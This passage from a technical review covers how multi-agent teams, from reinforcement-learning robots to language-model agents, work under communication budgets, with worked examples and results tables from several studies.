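As in ETCNet, a multiplier λ can turn this limit into a price for each message. Training adjusts the price after each episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(M - b)\big)$$

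The step size α controls how fast the price moves.

Suppose each episode offers 20 chances to send a message, worth 0.01, 0.02, up to 0.20, the limit is eight, and the agents respond immediately to each change in the penalty per message. With α = 0.002, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.12 over 15 episodes and stays there, because exactly eight messages are worth more than 0.12. The team ends up sending the eight most valuable messages without anyone having ranked them.

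In those 15 episodes, the team exceeds the limit by a total of 60 messages, which equals the final Lagrange multiplier divided by α. The average excess over 1,000 episodes is only 0.06 messages, but if the limit were a hard cap, the team would have broken it 15 times.

A larger step size adjusts the penalty per message faster but can overshoot. With α = 0.02, the penalty jumps to 0.24 after the first episode, so the team sends no messages in the second. It then alternates between twelve and four messages per episode. The average meets the limit of eight, but every other episode exceeds it.

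Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, show how much the penalty matters in practice. They used the same kind of update to limit casualties instead of messages in a StarCraft battle between two sides of eight units, with a target of zero casualties. The cost in the table is the number of units lost, plus the number of survivors in most episodes that end with enemies still alive.

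| Price | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the penalty counts as much as the reward. The learned weight rose too slowly to reach 1 in 100,000 steps. At a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid fighting and never won. If a penalty on messages has the same effect, a team may stop sending them early in training, before it has learned what they are useful for.

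### Shorter messages from the same policy

Gates, schedulers and triggers reduce the number of messages. Canesse and colleagues instead shortened each message with SLIM (Subdivided Lightweight Inter-agent Messaging).

In older systems such as CommNet and IC3Net, each agent sends the same list of numbers that it uses to summarise its own situation. If the designer cuts the list from 64 numbers to four, the agent must also choose its own actions using only four numbers. A team may then do badly because its messages are too short, or because its agents can no longer make full use of their own observations.

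SLIM separates the two:

1. One network turns the agent's observation into a detailed summary.
2. A second network compresses this summary into a short message, which the agent sends to its teammates.
3. In tasks where old information is useful, the agent stores every message, along with its sender and time.
4. An attention mechanism weighs the new and stored messages and combines them into one list.
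5. The agent chooses its action from this list and its own uncompressed summary.

The messages arrive in time for the same step's action. TarMAC, an earlier system that also separates messages from the policy, delivers them one step late.

Canesse and colleagues set the budget as σ × k × d ≤ β, where σ is the share of the team addressed, k is the number of rounds per step and d is how many numbers each message contains. This lets designers compare very different systems. Agents often lose little by addressing only nearby teammates because, according to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, distant agents' observations are often irrelevant. Extra rounds let information pass from neighbour to neighbour beyond radio range, but each round uses more of the budget.

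CommFormer uses two rounds of communication, so its messages are half as long as SLIM's at the same β. With β = 1, it can't address the whole team, because each message would have to be half a number.

Canesse and colleagues call k the message frequency, but it counts rounds within a step. The budget therefore doesn't account for steps in which an agent stays silent, so SLIM's results can't be compared directly with those of a gate or trigger. The budget also counts numbers instead of bits. If each number takes 32 bits, even β = 1 allows eight times as much data per step as one of the four-bit codes.

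Canesse and colleagues compared the systems on three main tasks. In predator-prey, agents with a narrow field of view search a grid for stationary prey. In Traffic Junction, cars that can't see each other follow fixed routes across an intersection and can only drive on or wait. In Navigation, agents that can't see each other steer towards separate goals, and their momentum makes precise control difficult. The table shows the results with the largest budget, β = 64.

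| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, easy: steps | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-prey, medium: steps | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy: success (%) | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Traffic Junction, medium: success (%) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Navigation: reward | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

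CommFormer failed to learn Navigation. In a larger version with 20 agents, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02.

Canesse and colleagues then trained each system at seven budgets, from 64 down to 1, with four runs for each. As the budget shrank, CommFormer's performance fell considerably. CommNet and IC3Net did poorly throughout or collapsed quickly, and TarMAC was fairly stable only in Navigation. SLIM's performance fell only slightly, with a small drop in Traffic Junction at the smallest budgets. In predator-prey, cutting the budget from 64 to 8 lengthened SLIM's average hunt from 4.97 to 5.01 steps in the easy version and from 12.57 to 13.1 in the medium version.

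Stored messages may account for part of SLIM's lead in predator-prey. Without them, SLIM needed 5.22 and 14.3 steps at β = 8. Storing messages uses no bandwidth, so it is a legitimate way to get more from a small budget, but it is different from separating the messages from the policy. SLIM stored nothing in Traffic Junction and Navigation, so its lead there must have another cause. Separation alone doesn't seem to explain the lead either, since TarMAC also has it and did much worse, possibly because of its one-step delay.

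### Taking the messages away

Shmueli and Shperberg tested how much messages help by removing them, using simulated robots whose joints were divided among several agents. Before acting, each agent normally receives its teammates' previous actions and part of their internal summaries. In the test, the agents acted without messages in every episode, but they still used messages when learning a simulator of the task and practising in it. The table shows the average reward and standard deviation over three runs.

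| Robot | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Ant, two agents | 1,836 ± 678 | 1,491 ± 80 |
| Four-legged Ant, four agents | 1,574 ± 304 | 1,657 ± 162 |
| Two-legged HalfCheetah, two agents | 2,527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1,303 |

The four-agent Ant did no worse without messages, and the two-agent Ant's 19% drop is within the normal variation between runs. HalfCheetah's reward fell by 61%, but the three runs without messages varied so much that the drop is only about two standard errors. The gap had already appeared halfway through training, so it wasn't just a temporary dip at the end.

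The test also doesn't show how well the robots would do if they had trained without messages. They practised with messages and then had to act without them, and some of the drop in performance may come from that mismatch. Shmueli and Shperberg suggest training a model without messages to find out whether a task needs them.

They don't explain why the robots differed, but the planning model suggests some possible reasons. A message is useful only if it tells the receiver something new that changes how it acts. Agents that control the same body may learn a good deal about each other from how it moves. That could be enough to keep a four-legged robot walking, while a two-legged runner may need more exact timing.

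How long the information stays true also matters. In Canesse and colleagues' predator-prey task, the prey never moves, so a team that remembers its position needs to hear it only once. The cars in Traffic Junction keep moving and can't see each other, so they constantly need new messages. This may be why Traffic Junction was the task where SLIM did worse as its messages got shorter. By contrast, the escort helicopter has only one piece of news worth sending in the whole flight. It never needs to announce its arrival, because both helicopters will reach the destination anyway.

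### Sending each teammate something different

A broadcast gives every teammate the same information, even if each needs a different part of it. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues, 2026) simulates a roadside unit that warns four vehicles about three hazards at an intersection. The unit divides its observation into eight to ten pieces, such as a hazard's movement or a sign of congestion, and each piece takes 48 bits to send. Some pieces are duplicated, out of date or contradictory. Each vehicle then drives on, slows down, brakes, or swerves left or right.

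To value a piece for a particular vehicle, Dehghani and colleagues compare how well the vehicle does with the full message and with everything except that piece. If U is the vehicle's expected contribution to the team's reward and Z the full set of pieces, the value of piece m is

$$v_m = U(Z) - U(Z \setminus \{m\})$$

If the vehicle would earn 0.40 with the full message and 0.45 with an outdated report removed from it, that report is worth −0.05, and the unit should leave it out.

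The unit can't calculate these values exactly because it doesn't have access to each vehicle's observations. Dehghani and colleagues therefore withheld random pieces before the vehicles acted, recorded the results and trained a network to predict them. Excluding pieces that made almost no difference, the network distinguished helpful pieces from harmful ones 68.4% of the time. The figure fell to 50.3%, about the same as guessing, when the vehicles always acted on the full message and the researchers chose which pieces to mark as withheld only afterwards.

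Although these estimates were imperfect, using them to choose pieces for each vehicle separately worked better than sending all four the same selection or choosing at random, at every budget between nothing and the full message. The advantage was clearest when the budget was small. With a quarter of the full budget, for example, the unit can send only two of eight pieces, so it matters a lot which two it chooses.

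The budget in this experiment applies to each link separately, which favours sending each recipient a different message. On a shared radio channel, one broadcast of two pieces could reach all four vehicles, while sending each vehicle a different selection would take four transmissions. A common message could then be four times as long for the same total bandwidth.

Even when the budget allowed sending everything, the best selection scored 0.465, 24% more than the full message's 0.374. Pynadath and Tambe showed that agents should share everything when messages are free, but they assumed that agents respond in the best possible way to whatever they receive, so useless information does no harm. The vehicles had a fixed policy that sometimes reacted badly to outdated or conflicting reports, so retraining them might remove some of the benefit of sending less. The score of 0.465 comes from trying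 every possible selection in the simulator, and Dehghani and colleagues don't claim that their learned method can match it.

### Messages that never arrive

The helicopters, SLIM and the roadside unit all use channels that never lose a message. On a real channel, sending less can make each loss more serious. Suppose a fifth of all messages are lost at random. If B sends its position at every step, A misses two in a row only 4% of the time. If B uses a trigger and its one update is lost, A takes the silence to mean that B hasn't moved far, and may be wrong about B's position for a long time.

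*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) tests ways to prepare a team for lost or damaged messages. The simplest is *message dropout*, which deletes random messages during training. The paper's own method adds a bonus to the reward when agents' actions depend on messages that arrived, and a penalty when they depend on messages that were lost or damaged. The table shows scores in a pursuit task, where the distance between agents determines how many messages fail.

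| Training | No loss | Light loss | Medium loss | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 75.9 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% dropout | 70.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| 20% dropout, bonus and penalty | 134.7 | 136.9 | 135.3 | 138.0 |

The team that trained with a perfect channel came to depend on it and scored almost nothing when the channel lost many messages. Dropout lowered the score by 7% on a perfect channel but made the team much more reliable on an imperfect one. The bonus and penalty nearly doubled the score, though individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 90.

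It is less clear that the more reliable teams made good use of their messages. Their scores barely changed under heavy message loss, which is close to having no communication, so they may have learned to do without messages. If so, they hardly need a communication budget for this task.

The team that trained without communication also had strange results. It scored 5.2 with a perfect channel and 71.2 under heavy loss, although lost messages shouldn't affect a team that doesn't use any. Perhaps the team received messages during the tests that it had never learned to interpret, and did better when they were lost. Its score of 71.2 is slightly higher than the dropout team's under the same conditions.

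A designer who knows how the real channel loses messages can train the team with the same pattern of loss. In a version of the landmark task, this improved the full method's score from −127.6 to −98.0 under medium message loss and from −128.0 to −107.0 under heavy loss, where closer to zero is better.

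## Teams of language-model agents with limits on speaking and listening

When language-model agents exchange messages, the provider charges both for the tokens the sender generates and for the tokens each recipient reads as part of its prompt. A robot, by contrast, uses almost no resources to receive a short radio message.

Suppose six agents discuss a question for three rounds, and in each round every agent writes a separate 200-token message to each of the other five. The team sends 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 messages, so it writes 18,000 message tokens and reads the same number. If each agent may hear from only one sender per round, the total falls to 18 messages.

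| Six agents, three rounds | Messages delivered | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate message to each teammate | 90 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| One message copied to all teammates | 90 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| The same, with old messages reread every round | 90 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| One sender per agent | 18 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

When agents broadcast, a limit on listening reduces how much they read but hardly changes how much they write. Rereading matters because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent has to put the earlier discussion back into the prompt whenever it needs to use it.

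In a simulated software company, *Tokenomics* (2026) found that 53.9% of tokens were input, 24.4% were output and 21.6% were reasoning. A survey, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), cites input-to-output ratios between 2:1 and 3:1 for teams arranged in a line, as equals or in a hierarchy, and more than 150:1 for coding agents. Much of that input is code and the agent's own history, which a cap on messages doesn't reduce. Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed, so raw token counts overstate the cost of rereading.

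### A formula for choosing whom to hear

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, limit how many teammates each agent hears from. Their system, DySCo, scores every possible sender j for every receiver i before each round:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha T_j + \beta c_j + \gamma D_{ij} + \delta H_{ij} - \eta L_j$$

T is the trust the sender has earned so far, c is the sender's stated confidence, D is how far the two agents disagree, H is how relevant the sender's role is to the receiver, and L is the expected cost of the message. Each agent hears from the k highest-scoring senders, and each sender writes a critique of at most 120 words. Trust rises when a checker approves of an agent's reasoning or when the agent agrees with the majority. The discussion stops early if the answers stop changing.

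Gou and Liu set the five weights by hand, so DySCo follows a fixed rule. They tested six agents for up to three rounds on mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that was already old. The table shows averages across the three tests.

| Senders per agent | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4 | 3,210 |
| 2 | 82.7 | 4,430 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 5,860 |
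| All 5, ordinary debate | 80.8 | 14,470 |

The choice of senders mattered, since two random senders gave only 78.9%. Fewer links account for only part of the token saving, because DySCo also shortens messages and stops discussions early. On the mathematics test, full-length messages would have raised its token use by 82% for 0.2 points more accuracy, and discussions without early stopping would have raised token use by 25%.

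The limit k also counts messages in only one direction. The sender needs the receiver's current answer and reasoning before it can write a critique, and the scoring formula requires every agent's answer. A team on separate machines would have to transmit all of this before the first counted message.

### Learning whom to connect

DySCo's formula does not change, even when its choices lead to poor results. In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to make the choice, under limits on how many messages each agent sends and receives per round.

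1. In the first round, every agent answers alone.
2. Before each later round, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round, processes each agent's last answer, its neighbours' answers and the differences between them.
3. From this, a further network gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 for how useful it would be at either end of a link. Agents with very low scores sit the round out.
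4. The program values each link at the product of the two agents' scores and works down from the highest. It adds a link unless that would break a limit or close a loop.
5. After the last round, the scores set the weight of each agent's vote on the final answer.

Suppose A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and each may send one message and receive one. A and B have the highest product of scores, 0.72, so A sends to B. A and C have the next highest, 0.45, but A has already sent its one message, so C sends to A. B can't send to C because that would close a loop. With six agents, the ban on loops allows at most 15 messages per round. Limiting each agent to two messages in each direction lowers the maximum to nine, and limiting each to one lowers it to five.

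During training, the network receives a reward when the team's final answer is right. The language model behind the agents, GPT-4.1 nano, stays unchanged.

In every experiment, two, three or four of the six agents turned adversarial in round three or four and began giving wrong answers with plausible arguments. Fan and colleagues found that, before training, a message from one such agent reduced a reliable agent's accuracy by 22% to 61%, depending on the test. The next table gives the team's accuracy in per cent under each limit.

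| Test | 2 adversaries: no limit | Limit 2 | Limit 1 | 4 adversaries: no limit | Limit 2 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 72.1 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 88.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 84.8 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
| MedQA, medicine | 61.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 56.5 |

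The limits did little harm and often helped when four agents were adversarial. A reliable agent then has only one reliable teammate, so a second link can only add bad advice. The largest gain was 5.9 points on MMLU, but the scores are consistent with a test of 153 questions, where that gain would be only nine more correct answers.

A limit of one reduced token use by only 2–5% on three of the tests and by about 27% on OpenBookQA. TodyComm already avoids links to adversaries, so there was often little left to cut.

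With no limit and four adversaries, TodyComm scored 80.5% on OpenBookQA, while AgentPrune, which fixes its links before the discussion starts, scored 39.2%. With two adversaries on MedQA, AgentPrune scored higher, with 66.7% to TodyComm's 61.0%. Fan and colleagues leave fully cooperative teams for later work, so their results mostly concern keeping bad messages out. An honest team could lose more under the same limits, because every message might contain something useful.

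### Bidding for the right to speak

*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DALA, a system that limits the number of tokens instead of the number of links. Its agents bid for permission to broadcast, and a central auctioneer decides who speaks.

Each agent first drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much reward the team would earn if the agent sent it. The agent's bid depends on how this value v compares with the other drafts in the round, and on the length L of the message:

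$$\text{bid}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_i - \bar v}{\sigma_v}\cdot\frac{1}{L_i}\right)$$

The auctioneer chooses the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits the round's token budget. This budget is the team's remaining tokens divided by the number of rounds left. For example, a team with 900 tokens for three rounds that uses 200 in the first can use 350 in the second.

Suppose the budget is 300 tokens. A bids 5 (in arbitrary units) for a 200-token message, B bids 4 for 150 tokens, and C bids 3 for 100. A's and B's messages together exceed the budget, so A and C win with a total bid of 8.

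Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction rule, each winner then pays the amount of value the others lose because it takes part. Without A, the winners would have been B and C, with a total of 7. With A, the others get only C's 3, so A pays 4. C pays nothing, because B wouldn't have fitted alongside A even without C. In theory, this makes honest bidding the best policy, since an agent's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays.

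The payment reduces the agent's reward during training:

$$r_i = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{task}} - \beta\,p_i$$

Here Δ is the team's progress on the task and p is the payment, which is zero for agents that don't win. Fan and colleagues trained the networks with MAPPO, which Xiong and Singh also used, and froze them for the tests. The agents used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which DALA steers without retraining.

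An agent can also send a summary of its draft, keywords or nothing instead of the full text, depending on the value per token. With a budget of a million tokens for the MMLU questions, agents sent the full text 49% of the time and nothing 3% of the time on humanities questions. With a tenth of that budget, they sent the full text 5% of the time and nothing 40% of the time.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Tokens, millions | GSM8K (%) | Tokens, millions |
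|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 82.1 | 0.15 | 85.4 | 3.5 |
| Debate | 83.7 | 1.5 | 90.2 | 22 |
| AgentPrune | 84.0 | 0.96 | 95.8 | 7.5 |
| DALA | 84.3 | 0.38 | 96.2 | 6.2 |

DALA did slightly better than AgentPrune, with fewer tokens, on both MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The size of the token saving on MMLU is unclear because Fan and colleagues also give DALA's total there as 0.18 million. Removing the payment from the reward nearly doubled average token use across the two tests and lowered accuracy on MMLU to 77.5%, worse than a single agent.

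The auction counts length twice, once in the bid, which is a message's value divided by its length, and again in the budget. Suppose a 200-token message is worth 10 and a 20-token message is worth 2. The bids are 0.05 and 0.10, so if there is room for only one, the auctioneer takes the short message and loses most of the value. Even so, accuracy fell by five or six points when bids were not divided by length.

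The formula also implies more silence than the agents showed. In every round, at least one draft must be no better than average, so the agent that wrote it bids zero and stays silent. In a team of five, that means at least 20% silence, far above the 3–6% that Fan and colleagues report for the large budget. Either the teams were much bigger or the tested program didn't follow the formula exactly.

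And the budget covers only the winners' messages. The losers have written drafts too, and somebody pays for those tokens.

### What gets lost in 64 tokens

TodyComm and DALA both measure success by the final answer, which can't show whether a team failed because a fact never arrived or because the recipient misused it. Chu and Shen (2026) separated these causes in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, using artificial tasks whose correct answers they could calculate exactly. They allowed 64, 256 or 1,024 delivered tokens per case, and a message sent to several recipients counted once for each. Agents could use up to 4,096 more tokens per call for reasoning.

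Agents that share only their estimates can lose information even with no limit on tokens. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. If they exchange only these estimates, neither learns whether the connectors match. In a harder version that added capacities and temperatures, teams that combined probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while teams that sent the underlying facts got all 60.

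Agents can combine their evidence by sharing only probabilities if each agent's evidence is independent, given the true answer and what everyone already knows. Suppose a shared inspection makes a machine three times as likely to be faulty as sound. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent's odds of a fault are then 3 × 7/3 = 7. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives odds of about 38, or a probability of 97%.

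Other losses came from agents not knowing what to send. In a lookup task, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another held the code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens, an agent that sent entries without knowing the code could fit seven, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The agent with the code guessed in the other 71, and the team got 74 of the 100 right. When the agent with the code asked first, the team got all 100 right. With 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fitted, and asking first no longer made a difference.

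The same was true with a more compact format. A 64-entry manual and the code took at most 33 tokens when written as hexadecimal digits in an agreed order. The comparison changed again with 1,024 entries. The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B, the larger of the two main models.

| Method | Entries | Tokens delivered | All tokens processed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send what fits | 16 or 64 | 61 | 4,680 | 74 of 100 |
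| Ask first | 16 or 64 | 28 | 12,203 | 100 of 100 |
| Send everything in hexadecimal | 1,024 | 244 | 5,095 | 22 of 25 |
| Ask first | 1,024 | 28 | 42,604 | 25 of 25 |

In the three hexadecimal failures, the reader received the complete manual but made a mistake in using it. With a reasoning allowance of 32,768 tokens, the same reader got all 25 right. Asking first avoided the mistakes and delivered a ninth as many tokens, but used eight times as much computation. It would therefore suit a team on a narrow radio channel better than a team that pays by the token.

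Chu and Shen also found losses caused by how they had divided the budget. In the connector task, the first of two speakers had 21 tokens and a guideline of two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted in 19 tokens. It usually left out the temperature requirement, and the team then got 53 of 60 right instead of all 60.

A bigger budget didn't always help, either. The smaller Qwen model failed to send the code in one of 100 cases with a budget of 64 tokens, four with 256 and six with 1,024. Gemma, a small model from another family, didn't send it in 32 of 50 cases, so asking first gave it no advantage.

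### One agent with the whole budget

Even a team that communicates perfectly might do worse than one agent that uses the whole token budget for its own reasoning. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when this happens for agents that vote on yes-or-no questions.

They measure an agent by its margin over chance, so that 55% accuracy is a margin of 0.10. When the margin is small, it grows with the tokens x that the agent spends, roughly as x to the power β. In the team, groups of b agents send their votes to an aggregator, which passes on the majority view, and the results of several groups can go to a further aggregator in the same way. For weak voters, one such layer multiplies the margin by

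$$\alpha = \gamma\big(\rho + (1-\rho)\,g_b\big)$$

The fidelity γ is the share of the margin that the message preserves. The correlation ρ measures how often agents make the same mistakes. The factor g_b is the gain from a majority vote among b independent agents, which is 1.875 for five agents.

A team of five agents with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2 has α = 1.53. Each agent spends 2,000 tokens on reasoning and 200 on writing a message, which takes another 200 to read, so the team uses 12,000 in total. A single agent that spends all 12,000 on reasoning has six times as many as each team member, so its margin is 6^β times theirs. The team wins if this factor is less than α, as it is when β = 0.2 (1.43) but not when β = 0.3 (1.71).

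A small budget favours the single agent even at β = 0.2. If the budget is 2,500 tokens, the messages take 2,000, which leaves each voter 100 to think with. The single agent has 25 times as many, which multiplies its margin by 1.90.

For larger teams with many layers, Liu and colleagues prove two conditions. The gain α must exceed 1, or the team's margin shrinks towards zero as layers are added. In the example, agents that share nearly all their mistakes, with ρ = 0.9, fall just below this line. The team's growth rate must also beat the single agent's:

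$$s = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log b} > \beta$$

With five agents per group and α = 1.53, s is 0.26. The paper also proves that s can never exceed one half, so if a single agent improves at least as fast as the square root of its budget, adding voters can't make a team improve faster than that agent. When s exceeds β, the team still does worse than the single agent below a minimum budget, which rises in proportion to the amount of budget each message uses.

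Layers of aggregators are useful only because each aggregator can read a limited amount. A single aggregator without that limit could read every message and always do at least as well as the layers.

The only test in the paper is a simulation that follows the model's assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real agents behave this way. To use the model, a designer would first have to measure β, γ and ρ for the task. The model's agents can also only vote, whereas real agents can pass on half-finished work.

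### Building on a teammate's progress

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared directory and no assigned roles. Each agent claimed a different approach, posted results to a common log, and was told to adopt a teammate's approach only if it scored clearly better. They compared the teams' results with the best result from the same number of agents working separately.

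Park and colleagues mainly tested their agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, each with six to ten levels. They ran the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, because newer ones solve the games easily and leave little room for improvement.

| Team size | Games solved by the team (%) | Solved by as many separate agents (%) | Separate agents needed to match the team |
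|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 33 |

Three communicating agents therefore did as well as about four times as many agents working separately, and five did as well as nearly seven times as many. The gain came from a few of the 25 games. In one of them, single agents failed in all 64 attempts, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

The likely reason is that a team needs only one member to get past each obstacle. Suppose a task has three stages. A would take 1, 5 and 2 hours over them, and B would take 4, 1 and 3. Either needs eight hours alone. If each passes on its progress as soon as it completes a stage, the team finishes in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours. In symbols, if X is agent i's time for stage j,

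$$T_{\text{separate}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}$$

The advantage disappears if there is only one stage or if agents can't tell that a stage is complete. It shrinks if all the agents pursue the same idea at once, which is how shared mistakes appear in this model.

Park and colleagues saw the same pattern when four agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. One agent, whose version had fallen behind at 1,993 bytes, borrowed part of a teammate's design and reached 1,959. The teammate then cut the combined version to 1,957. The best of four agents working separately finished at 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

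Separate agents did better when computation was scarce. In the puzzle games, they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. In two games where communication normally helped, Park and colleagues gave five agents a fifth of the usual number of moves each, and the teams did worse than a single agent with the usual number. When each team member had the usual number, the teams beat a single agent with five times as many.

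Communication also did not improve results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the official check runs only at the end. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of tasks, against 62.4% for two agents working separately, counting the better of their two attempts. With only two team runs over 89 tasks, the gap is too small to show that communication did harm. The separate agents also submitted two final answers per task, while each pair submitted one.

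Park and colleagues calculate that separate agents would need 3.8 to 4.9 times as many output tokens to match the teams on the puzzle games. This doesn't count the tokens agents read. Team members also have to read the shared log, so the full saving could be smaller, especially if they read far more than they write, as in other coding work.

These results are broadly consistent with the voting model. In both, a team does worse when messages use up a small budget, and agents that reason alike add little. They differ in what a message can achieve, since a vote adds a little evidence about one answer, while a tested partial solution can save a teammate hours of work. Communication is therefore most likely to help on long tasks where agents can check their progress, and a single agent or separate attempts are the safer choice for short questions.

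### Who does the learning

| System | What decides who communicates | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| DySCo | A scoring formula | Nothing, though trust scores change during a discussion |
| TodyComm | A trained network | The network that picks the links |
| DALA | An auction with learned bids | The networks that guide drafts and value them |
| Chu and Shen's teams | A fixed speaking order | Nothing |
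| Park and colleagues' teams | Each agent, following a fixed prompt | Nothing |

Unlike the football robots, these agents do not learn in a decentralised way. TodyComm and DALA are trained centrally in advance, like most of the gates for smaller networks, and the language models themselves never change.

TodyComm and DALA also need a central component while they run. TodyComm's network processes every agent's answer before it picks the links, and DALA's auctioneer needs every bid. Neither system counts this traffic towards the agents' limits. In the six-agent example, sending each 200-token answer to a controller for three rounds would take 3,600 tokens, as many as the one-sender limit allows for the agents' messages to each other.
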